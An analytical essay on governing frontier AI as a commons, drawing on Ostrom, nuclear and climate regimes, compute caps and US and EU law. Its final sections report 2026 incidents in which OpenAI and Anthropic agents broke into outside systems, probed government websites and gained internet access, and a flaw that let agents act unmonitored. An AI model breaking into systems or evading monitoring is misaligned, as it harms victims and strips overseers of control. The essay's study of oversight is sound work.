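Detection has not always led to effective punishment. The IAEA can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has a veto. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Sanctions have not made it disarm. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

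Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The inspections probably helped keep the number down, but it is hard to say how much because other factors also mattered. Making the material for a bomb requires large plants that are difficult to hide, many countries had allies to protect them, and others may never have wanted a bomb. The two superpowers also agreed that fewer countries should have one.

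The regime limited the number of builders much better than it restrained those who had already built. An AI agreement on the same model might stop new developers from reaching the frontier while leaving the existing ones largely unsupervised.

| Regime | Who monitored | Who could sanction | What probably explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Governments, with independent scientists measuring the air | Members together, through trade and funding | Few producers, available substitutes and a price for staying out |
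| Kyoto | Governments, with expert reviewers | A compliance committee, but only over states that stayed | Large emitters had no target or could leave |
| Paris | Governments, with expert reviewers | Nobody | Cheaper technology and local benefits, but little pressure to make costly cuts |
| Nuclear | IAEA and regional inspectors, plus intelligence agencies | The Security Council, exporters and powerful states | Scarce material, security guarantees and pressure from the superpowers |

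In the ozone and nuclear cases, people outside the official system found cheating that it had missed, which supports having many overseers. But stopping the cheating took a government with authority over the factories or a group of states that could impose serious losses. The overseers were also checking compliance with a common rule, either a limit on CFCs or a ban on new nuclear states. The bodies that deal with AI have no equivalent limit to enforce.

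### Do AI's many bodies work together?

Three years after Cihon and colleagues, Tallberg and colleagues described the global governance of AI as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Using a Council of Europe inventory, they counted 166 initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021. Most of the international rules were soft law, meaning non-binding recommendations and principles. Regime complexes on other issues had suffered from forum shopping and inconsistent rules, and Tallberg and colleagues left to later research the question of whether AI's would too.

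A 2025 study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg covered more than 100 institutions. According to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the study found that the institutions had no hierarchy, were concentrated in Europe and had only a weak division of labor.

Guey and colleagues compared 15 institutions and agreements, including WAICO, an organisation that China proposed in 2025. They scored how much each emphasised several principles, added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. All eight Western and like-minded bodies scored below zero, and the European Union's AI Act scored lowest, at −2. WAICO's proposed design scored +2. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre is forming, open to any state and devoted mainly to helping countries that have fallen behind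 in AI.

However, the index subtracts safety from sovereignty, which treats the two as opposites. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also did not test whether other people would give the same scores. Their scores are better evidence that the bodies have different priorities than that their rules conflict. When they wrote in June 2026, WAICO had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

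People who work with the rules describe less of a clash. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April meeting whose participants broadly agreed that the growing number of instruments was not a problem in itself. A draft report discussed there counted 15 layers of AI governance in 2025, up from eight in 2020. Participants worried that organisations spend effort reconciling overlapping duties instead of improving their practices, and some thought this was hardest on small organisations and public agencies. Participants suggested documents showing how the frameworks' requirements correspond, so that a company complying with one can see that it largely satisfies the others. They also warned that forcing the rules to agree could reduce them all to the weakest version. The remarks were anonymous, and the meeting did not measure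 whether any framework had made AI safer.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* likewise calls consolidation premature and prefers the present diversity of institutions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Ostrom's field studies in support of such networks. Some scholars of the commons hold that the same logic underlies the principles for governing local and global commons (*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*), but the field studies supported layered institutions less strongly than local self-government. The studies provide little evidence that loosely connected international bodies can restrain a powerful developer.

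In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Floridi thinks the growing number of declarations does harm. He compares them to a currency that loses value when a central bank prints too much of it. Each declaration calls AI governance urgent but nothing follows, so companies and governments learn that they can ignore the next one. The public may meanwhile assume that somebody is in control and stop pressing for binding rules.

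He accepts soft law that prepares the way for binding law, as earlier principles did for the AI Act, but objects to soft law that replaces it. He suggests four signs of the useful kind: a date for review or expiry, a timetable for a binding successor, specific duties for named parties, and some monitoring. He finds none of these in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics or in the latest summit declaration. Of the best-known instruments, he judges that only the OECD's AI principles arguably prepare the way for binding law.

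Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely, but he does not test this with data. His evidence that people stop responding comes mostly from research on warnings and from the technology industry's record of regulating itself. He gives good reasons to doubt that another declaration will help, but less reason to think the earlier ones made matters worse.

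He also co-wrote a 2024 article that proposed strengthening the existing institutions as the most realistic path (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024). His later paper explains why that might not happen by itself. Powerful states and companies can choose among weak bodies, so those best able to build a stronger one have the least reason to. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, explains the deadlock more specifically. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its own AI industry by treaty, and that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential models.

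Nuclear governance shows that scattered arrangements can grow into a stronger regime. But 23 years passed between the first atomic bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Floridi notes that it took several crises to produce the treaty. He doubts that institutions will have that much time with AI, whose capabilities change within months.

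## Which conditions for a successful commons frontier AI meets

The farmers and fishers whom Elinor Ostrom studied could usually see their resource, knew many of the other users, and suffered if they ruined it. In the 1990s, she and other scholars of the commons began to ask how many of their findings would hold at a global scale. Frontier AI has some of the features that made them doubtful and lacks others.

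### Why global resources are harder

In 1999, Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons to expect trouble with global resources:

- **Scale.** The more people use a resource, the harder it is for them to organise, agree on rules and enforce them.
- **Cultural diversity.** It preserves many ways of managing resources, but makes shared interests harder to find, especially between rich and poor countries.
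- **Linked resources.** Climate and biodiversity affect each other in more complicated ways than a forest and the grassland beside it.
- **Fast change.** Lessons from the past go out of date before people can use them.
- **Unanimity.** A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins.
- **Only one globe.** People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but nobody can move to another planet.

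The last of these weakens the case for learning by experiment. Ostrom and colleagues describe a satellite image of the grasslands where Russia, Mongolia and China meet. Russia and China had both imposed collective farms and permanent settlements, and China later divided its land among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture and more than a third of the Chinese pasture had deteriorated. In Mongolia, where herders still moved between seasonal pastures as groups, only a tenth had deteriorated. Researchers could compare the three systems because each covered a separate area of grassland. An AI disaster that crossed borders would leave no separate cases to compare.

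Speed and the need for unanimity are also serious problems for AI. Scale is less of a problem, at least among developers, because only a small number of them build frontier AI, whereas the 1999 paper dealt with six billion resource users.

Four years later, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, listed five conditions that make a commons easier to govern, though few places meet all of them. The first is that users can monitor the resource and its use at low cost. The second is that technology, population and the economy change at a moderate pace. The third is that people meet often and know each other well. The fourth is that they can keep outsiders out at low cost, and the fifth is that they support monitoring and enforcement.

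Frontier AI clearly fails the condition on pace. It partly meets the condition on personal contact, because many researchers at the leading American companies have worked for one of the others. Few people at the Chinese companies are part of this network, however. Whether anyone can monitor training or keep newcomers out depends largely on computer chips.

### Stern's comparison

Paul Stern, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, examined the differences in more detail in *Design principles for global commons* (2011), which asks how far Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies. The first two columns below give his comparison, and the last extends it to frontier AI.

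| | Local natural resources | Global commons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic scale | Local | Global | A few sites, with global effects |
| Number of users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions | About ten builders, with hundreds of millions of customers |
| Awareness of the damage | People use the resource deliberately and live off it | Damage is a by-product that matters little to most users | Damage would be a by-product, but builders know of the risk |
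| Interests and power | Gains and losses stay mainly within the group | Losses fall on other places and generations, and users differ in power | Builders gain most, while a catastrophe could hit anyone |
| Culture and institutions | Similar | Varied | Similar companies, but rival states |
| Recovery | Within a generation | Longer than a generation | Quick after small accidents, perhaps never after a catastrophe |
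| Understanding the system | Possible without much scientific training | Complex, with limited ability to predict | Complex, even for its builders |
| Stability of the system | Variable, but stable in how it works | The way it works keeps changing | New capabilities within months |
| Learning from other places | Possible | Difficult | Possible for small failures only |

AI therefore fits neither of Stern's categories. It has fewer developers than many irrigation canals have farmers, and those developers know about the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But AI is more like the climate in how losses are distributed and how hard it is to recover from them.

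Stern concluded that most of Ostrom's principles still apply to global resources and technological risks, but that several need changing. He also added four. His revised list runs as follows:

1. *Clear boundaries.* Stern judged this inapplicable, because nobody can draw a meaningful boundary around the climate or its users.
2. *Rules that suit the conditions.* This may apply. Carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet for at least a thousand years, so a suitable rule might set an emissions budget for forty years instead of a target for one future year.
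3. *Meaningful participation* in making the rules by the whole range of people who have an interest in the resource or feel the effects of its use.
4. *Independent monitoring* of the resource and its use, by monitors who answer to those people. The biggest users can measure their own use best, but have a reason to underreport it.
5. *Graduated sanctions.* These matter as much as in a village, though offenders and victims may live in different countries or even different centuries.
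6. *Cheap ways to settle disputes.* The parties share no political system, and some of them may not have been born yet.
7. *Active help from higher authorities*, which should delegate power and supply knowledge so that smaller bodies can make rules. Permission alone is not enough.
8. *Nested layers*, which should also help local groups learn from each other and stop them from passing their costs on to outsiders.
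9. *Investment in science*, so that people know what to monitor and what to punish.
10. *Scientific analysis combined with broad deliberation*, because parties with different interests will interpret uncertain results differently.
11. *Planning for change*, so that institutions can adapt as knowledge grows.
12. *A variety of institutional types*, which raises the problem of finding combinations that work.

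The additions are especially relevant to AI. Stern warned that when knowledge is poor, users are tempted to act on the most optimistic forecast. Bostrom's work on unilateral action shows why this temptation matters when any one of several developers can go ahead alone.

His revision of the seventh and eighth principles also limits what Ostrom's followers can claim. He thought that giving smaller bodies more freedom could be counterproductive if they can shift the damage onto others. A village that fishes out its own bay has a reason to change its rules, but a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules may gain jobs and taxes while most of the added risk falls abroad.

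### What use takes away

Garrido-Merchán extends his point about datasets to every layer of AI, from data to energy, arguing that using any layer leaves less for others in some respect that matters for governance. He follows Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, who in 2007 analysed knowledge as a commons because the labour and machines that maintain it are limited.

The claim is true, but it is weak evidence of a commons because almost everything depends on limited labour. Even a radio weather forecast, the standard example of a public good, needs forecasters and transmitters. Identifying exactly what runs out in each case is more useful, because that determines which rules would help.

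**Training data** do not run out when a developer copies them. Published text is close to a public good, although a website can turn part of it into a toll good by requiring a login or a licence. But heavy copying strains the servers that hold the data. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that download traffic for its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. The future supply of human writing may also shrink if people ask an AI model instead of posting questions and answers publicly. The common-pool problem is therefore to maintain the servers and the supply of new material.

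**Model weights** are a toll good while the developer keeps them secret, because it can charge for access and serving another user takes only computing time. After release they are much closer to a public good, since nobody can recall the copies. In a 2021 article, reproduced in part in the P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, David Rozas and colleagues considered which of Stern's obstacles apply to shared digital goods such as Wikipedia and free software. They dropped the one about degradation, because use does not wear such goods out, and the one about learning, because these communities have found ways to learn from experience. They kept most of the obstacles from size, conflicting interests and cultural differences. Their reasoning is encouraging for anyone who wants to share a harmless model, but when a model is dangerous, the problem is that copies never wear out.

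**Computing power** can run out because two users cannot use the same chip at the same time. But the owner of a data centre can easily exclude other users, so computing power is an ordinary private good. Universities that buy machines through a consortium share property, much like farmers who buy a tractor together. Ostrom's principles may help the consortium's members divide up the time, but the members don't have to solve the problem of keeping outsiders out, which made fisheries difficult to manage.

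**Evaluation knowledge** is partly a public good, because everyone can use a published method for testing models. Secret test questions, however, can be used up. If a developer can record the questions that testers put to its model, it can train the next model to answer them, which makes them a less accurate measure of that model's ability. An evaluator with 1,000 secret questions who exposes 100 in each test has enough for ten tests, so ten developers that each want one test a year would use them up in a year. Leaks are also hard to prevent, so secret test questions are closer to a true common-pool resource than most parts of AI are.

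**Safety from catastrophe** is a public good, since one person's safety takes nothing from another's. Stern nevertheless wrote of "common-pool hazards", and a limited budget of risk makes the idea precise. If people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and each large training run carried a 0.1% chance, developers could make about ten runs within the budget. Each run would leave less of the budget for the others, just as each catch leaves fewer fish.

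Frontier AI differs from a fishery in that a harmless training run does not by itself make the next one more dangerous, while every fish caught leaves one fewer in the sea. Risk builds up only if a run leaves something behind, such as released weights or a published technique that makes dangerous models cheaper to build. People also choose how much risk to accept, whereas the size of a fish stock is a physical fact.

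Hardin's arithmetic requires only a private gain and a shared loss, so it can still apply when nothing is depleted. But his herdsmen bear the whole loss between them, and AI developers may not. Suppose that a risky run earns its developer 1 and does 20 of expected damage to the world, of which the ten developers together suffer 0.5. The run leaves the ten jointly better off by 0.5, so they would agree to allow it even if they trusted each other completely and enforced every promise. Developers who expect to die in a catastrophe have a stronger reason to hold back, but they still count mainly their own loss. Self-government among developers can therefore end a race that none of them wants, but it cannot make them take account of harm to everyone else.

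### The eight principles applied to frontier AI

For these reasons, the most relevant test treats AI developers as the users of the commons and the risk they create as the thing to govern.

In 2026 about five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) train models at or near the frontier, and several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are not far behind. Their chips come through a narrower supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15%. Companies owned 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing power, so the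 exact shares are uncertain.

Open-weight models make the group of users harder to define. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both figures rest largely on benchmarks, which may miss weaknesses in open models, and the gap changes with every major release. But if a closed model developed a dangerous ability, overseers might have only months before people could run a similar model outside their control.

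Training methods also improve quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

The table keeps the finer division of the first, second and fourth principles that Cox and colleagues used in their review of field studies.

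| Principle | Result | Reason | Current fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear group of users | Holds for now | Frontier training needs many scarce chips | About five American developers and several Chinese ones |
| 1b. Clear boundaries of the resource | Fails | Harm can cross borders, and nobody can recall released weights | Open models trailed by about three months on average in 2025 |
| 2a. Rules that suit the conditions | Fails | Nobody knows the safe level, and technical limits soon go out of date | The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months |
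| 2b. Benefits in proportion to costs | Fails | Developers and investors take most of the profit, while everyone shares the risk | Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China |
| 3. Users can change the rules | Holds in part | Developers can influence rules, but most people at risk cannot | Citizens elsewhere cannot vote for the governments with the most power over developers |
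| 4a. Monitors are present | Holds in part | Large data centres are easy to find, but their buildings hide what the chips are doing | Satellite images and building permits reveal many of the largest sites |
| 4b. Monitors answer to those affected | Holds in part | Outside testers usually need the developer's permission | The European Union can demand access to general-purpose models on its market, but most countries have no such power |
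| 5. Graduated sanctions | Holds in part | States can fine companies, but sanctions between states are weak | The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Fails | Lawsuits can outlast several generations of models, and states share no court for AI | Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice |
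| 7. Outside recognition | Holds in part | Developers may write their own safety policies, but joint limits could break competition law | American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output |
| 8. Nested layers | Holds in part | Companies, states and international bodies all have rules, but the top layer is weak | No international body can license or stop a training run |

The principles are not equally important, so counting how many frontier AI meets would be misleading. In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, accountable monitors and a fair division of costs separated successes from failures most clearly. In frontier AI, costs are not divided fairly and arrangements for accountable monitoring are patchy. The one principle it clearly meets, a small and identifiable group of users, is one that Stern expected global commons to lack.

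A small group of companies is easier to regulate, but its members can also be too powerful. A few thousand farmers who share a river need each other's goodwill, while a company with its own chips, data and engineers needs much less from others. Stern noted that large corporations can escape some of the harm from a damaged resource by moving to another country or another line of business. He also saw reputation as a partial remedy, since firms will sometimes accept costly rules to keep the trust of customers and investors. Reputation works better for faults that customers can observe than for a small chance of catastrophe.

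Some of the failures are easier to repair than others. Governments could exempt safety agreements from competition law, and developers could give independent testers access and give up the right to withdraw it at will. Bringing benefits and costs into proportion would take larger changes, such as strict liability with compulsory insurance, and even those would not work for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

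### A limit on training runs as a fishing quota

Of the proposals, a limit on large training runs most resembles a traditional commons rule. If states agreed on a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations per run, as in MacAskill's plan for an international project, ten developers subject to it could be compared with ten boats that may each catch 100 tons of fish a year.

Both rules set a number that inspectors can, in principle, check. A harbour official can weigh a catch, and an inspector can look for the machines that a large training run needs. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 to 2025, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A developer would need about 290,000 of them to finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days. With cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station supplies.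 Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a run of this size would still be hard to hide from a government that looked for it.

The two rules also cause similar disputes over who gets what. Ostrom and colleagues observe that regulators typically give rights to those who have used a resource in the past, so latecomers have to pay a high price or stay out. Quotas based on past training would favour today's leading companies. Poorer countries might see such a rule as a way to keep them behind, as many did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers. States would also have to decide whose quota a training run counts against if, for example, an American company trains a model in Norway on rented machines. Stern describes the same difficulty with the climate, where a country's responsibility depends heavily on whether one counts the fuel it burns or the fuel used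 to make the goods it buys.

For decades, limits on the total catch in the North Pacific halibut fishery protected the fish, but individual boats had no set share. Crews raced to catch as much as they could before the fleet reached the limit, which wasted money, endangered the fishers and lowered the quality of the fish. Individual quotas later removed the reason to race. A worldwide limit on total AI training without individual shares would likewise reward developers who started early and skipped their safety tests.

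The comparison with fisheries is less helpful when allowances can be sold. In many fisheries, owners may sell their quotas, and one boat catching 1,000 tons reduces the stock by as much as ten boats catching 100 tons each. Dietz and colleagues report that tradable permits worked very well for sulphur dioxide and for lead in the United States. But if one AI developer bought the other nine allowances and combined them, it could do a single training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, ten times the size that the rule was meant to prevent. The danger depends more on the most capable system than on the total amount of training. A safe rule would have to forbid such combinations and, when a developer trains an existing model further, count the computation already used to train it.

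For the same reason, cheating has different consequences in a fishery than in AI development. If one of ten boats with equal quotas takes twice its share, the total catch is 10% too high, and the fishery can lower next year's quotas to make up for it. If one of ten developers secretly makes a training run of twice the permitted size and the resulting model is dangerous, the other nine cannot make up for it by training less.

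Fishery scientists can also estimate the size of a stock, even if the estimate is poor. The estimates behind Canada's cod quotas were flawed because they treated separate populations as one and relied on catches from offshore boats. AI has no stock to estimate, so a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations is a proxy for a level of danger that nobody can measure. Developers who think the number is arbitrary will be less willing to respect it. In Maine, fishers who did not believe the models behind the rules for cod and similar fish often broke those rules, while lobster fishers, who had helped shape their own rules, mostly followed them.

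A permit scheme also tends not to protect what it does not cover, as Dietz and colleagues found with fish species outside the trading rules. A cap on training does not cover the computation people use to run a finished model, even though a model often performs better with more time to work on a problem.

Hausenloy and colleagues expected better training methods to erode any such limit, and within two years that had begun to happen. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used roughly a sixth as many and did better on most benchmarks. A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4 and allowed DeepSeek-V3. Fishing regulators face a similar problem when they limit days at sea and crews respond by buying stronger engines, but engine power grows more slowly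 than training efficiency, which doubles about every eight months.

Lowering the cap over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would make it harder to enforce. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would have to fall to 10<sup>25</sup> after about four and a half years to block the same level of performance. A run of that size needs only about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days and 4 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply without attracting notice. Many more companies, universities and governments could afford it, so the group of users would grow as their activity became harder to detect.

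New technology might make monitoring cheaper again. Dietz and colleagues point out that private grazing land was expensive to protect until the invention of barbed wire. Chips that securely record how much training they have done could have a similar effect, if manufacturers built the feature in and rival states trusted it. The millions of chips already in use lack this feature, so each year of delay adds to the computing power that cannot be monitored this way.

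## How AI governance by many bodies has performed since 2023

Until chips can record the training done on them, outsiders who want to govern frontier AI have to rely on laws, company promises, and evaluators to whom the companies grant access. The record of all three goes back only to 2023, and much of it comes from companies' disclosures about themselves. No single authority governed AI over the same years, so nobody can say whether one would have done better.

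In each episode, competition may have weakened someone's restraint, or one party's restraint may have led others to show restraint too. Sometimes neither happened, and several companies were reacting to the same scare.

### Promises without an inspector

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. They found evidence for an average of 53% of the indicators per company. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

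The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%, or about 8 of a possible 48 points (three indicators for each of 16 companies). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points awarded, and the other eleven scored zero.

A zero means only that a company published nothing showing that it kept the promise. The company may have excellent security but prefer not to describe it, and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. But security is a weakest-link good, and without evidence a government can't tell whether a company is protecting its security details or neglecting security. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

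The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, or the companies already doing the most may have chosen to join. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023, so they could not measure whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

Published safety policies are a clearer case of one company's example spreading. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, listing dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind the next spring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by the following February, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 published policies in March 2025. But publishing a policy requires little of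 a company, and each company wrote its own.

### Laws that copy one another

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Most of the large American developers signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can fine companies and demand that they withdraw models from the European market, but it can't stop a training run in another country. It has had these powers too briefly for anyone to judge how well it uses them.

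In July 2026, the EU postponed the act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review. One argument from supporters of the delay was that the rules would hold European firms back against foreign competitors. In this case, rivalry did weaken a binding law, though not its rules for frontier models.

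In the United States, California acted first. Its governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers, then signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor then signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. A Utah bill used the same training threshold and reporting deadline as California's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that also uses that threshold and adds independent audits.

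| Rule | Training threshold (operations) | Main duties of large developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |
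| Utah HB 286 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days | Died in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Manage risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents | In Congress, under revision |

Other states thus followed one state's law, much as Elinor Ostrom hoped that places would copy what worked. But California's law had been in force for only weeks when Utah's legislature took up its bill, so legislators had no results to go by when they copied the text. Copying also spreads flaws. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, by the spring of 2028 a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would match one of 10<sup>26</sup> from the start of 2026, yet fall outside all four American texts.

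Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law, which gives outsiders a standard to hold it to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without some of the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI denied it. Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

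SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but two other California bills from 2025 dealt with who might check AI models and developers. SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. This resembles the regulatory markets Hadfield and Clark proposed, except that developers could choose whether to take part. A lenient certifier would have been selling protection from lawsuits, so the scheme depended on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

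Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. Employers must tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions, and companies may not offer therapy in which an AI system replaces the therapist. A state can enforce such laws against local employers and clinics without knowing how developers trained a model, so state governments are better suited to regulating these uses than the risks of frontier training.

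### Washington against the states

The technology industry wants one rulebook. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The CCIA, a trade association, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that rests on the CCIA's own assumptions. At a debate in December, its president, Matt Schruers, complained that some laws require online services to verify their users' ages while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

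Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety. Vincent Ostrom similarly argued that the size of the governing body should match the size of the problem.

Those who wanted to override the states have tried several ways since 2025:

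- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds. His order presented American AI companies as competitors in a race with foreign adversaries.
- In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which a House committee had approved without dissent. The bill then died.
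- In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states opposed the suspension.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws.

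None of these had become a federal statute by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have weakened state regulation even without a statute. In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once because of local objections, so federal pressure was not the only cause.

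The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach. Federal law would set minimum requirements, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

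A floor would set the common minimum that is still needed when people disagree about values, and states could experiment above it. Companies would not get the single rulebook they want, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. That could be hard to judge, since a state might demand faster incident reports but fewer audits than the floor requires.

Having several centres of authority has mattered a good deal in this dispute. A president who opposed state regulation could discourage it but not abolish it, because states don't need his permission to legislate.

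### Who found out when agents broke into real systems

Monitoring has failed in ways that few of the laws anticipated. In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States announced government institutes for testing frontier models. Both rely largely on voluntary access, though they have found real faults. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

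The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened inside companies' own training and testing, where an examination just before release comes too late.

| Incident | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests that began in April | Anthropic | 30 July |
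| OpenAI agents probed US government websites during the summer | OpenAI | September |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September | OpenAI | Within a week |

In the first case the victim raised the alarm, and in the others the company whose agents were responsible informed the public. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, were not in a position to catch the July attack, but they published detailed accounts of it six weeks later. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

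They did find weaknesses that might have led to others. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

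The developers may have disclosed incidents partly because others could expose them. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own reasons to speak up, and once it did, OpenAI could hardly stay silent. Anthropic disclosed its breaches two weeks later, and a further incident in September. It is impossible to tell whether it would have done so without the publicity about OpenAI. If an agent did harm inside its developer's own systems, there would be no outside victim to report it.

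### Evaluators inside the companies

After the July attack, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need to work inside the companies. It pointed out that a test of the finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Such a test also reveals little about how a company would respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it hopes to do this work, but the July attack supports its point about timing.

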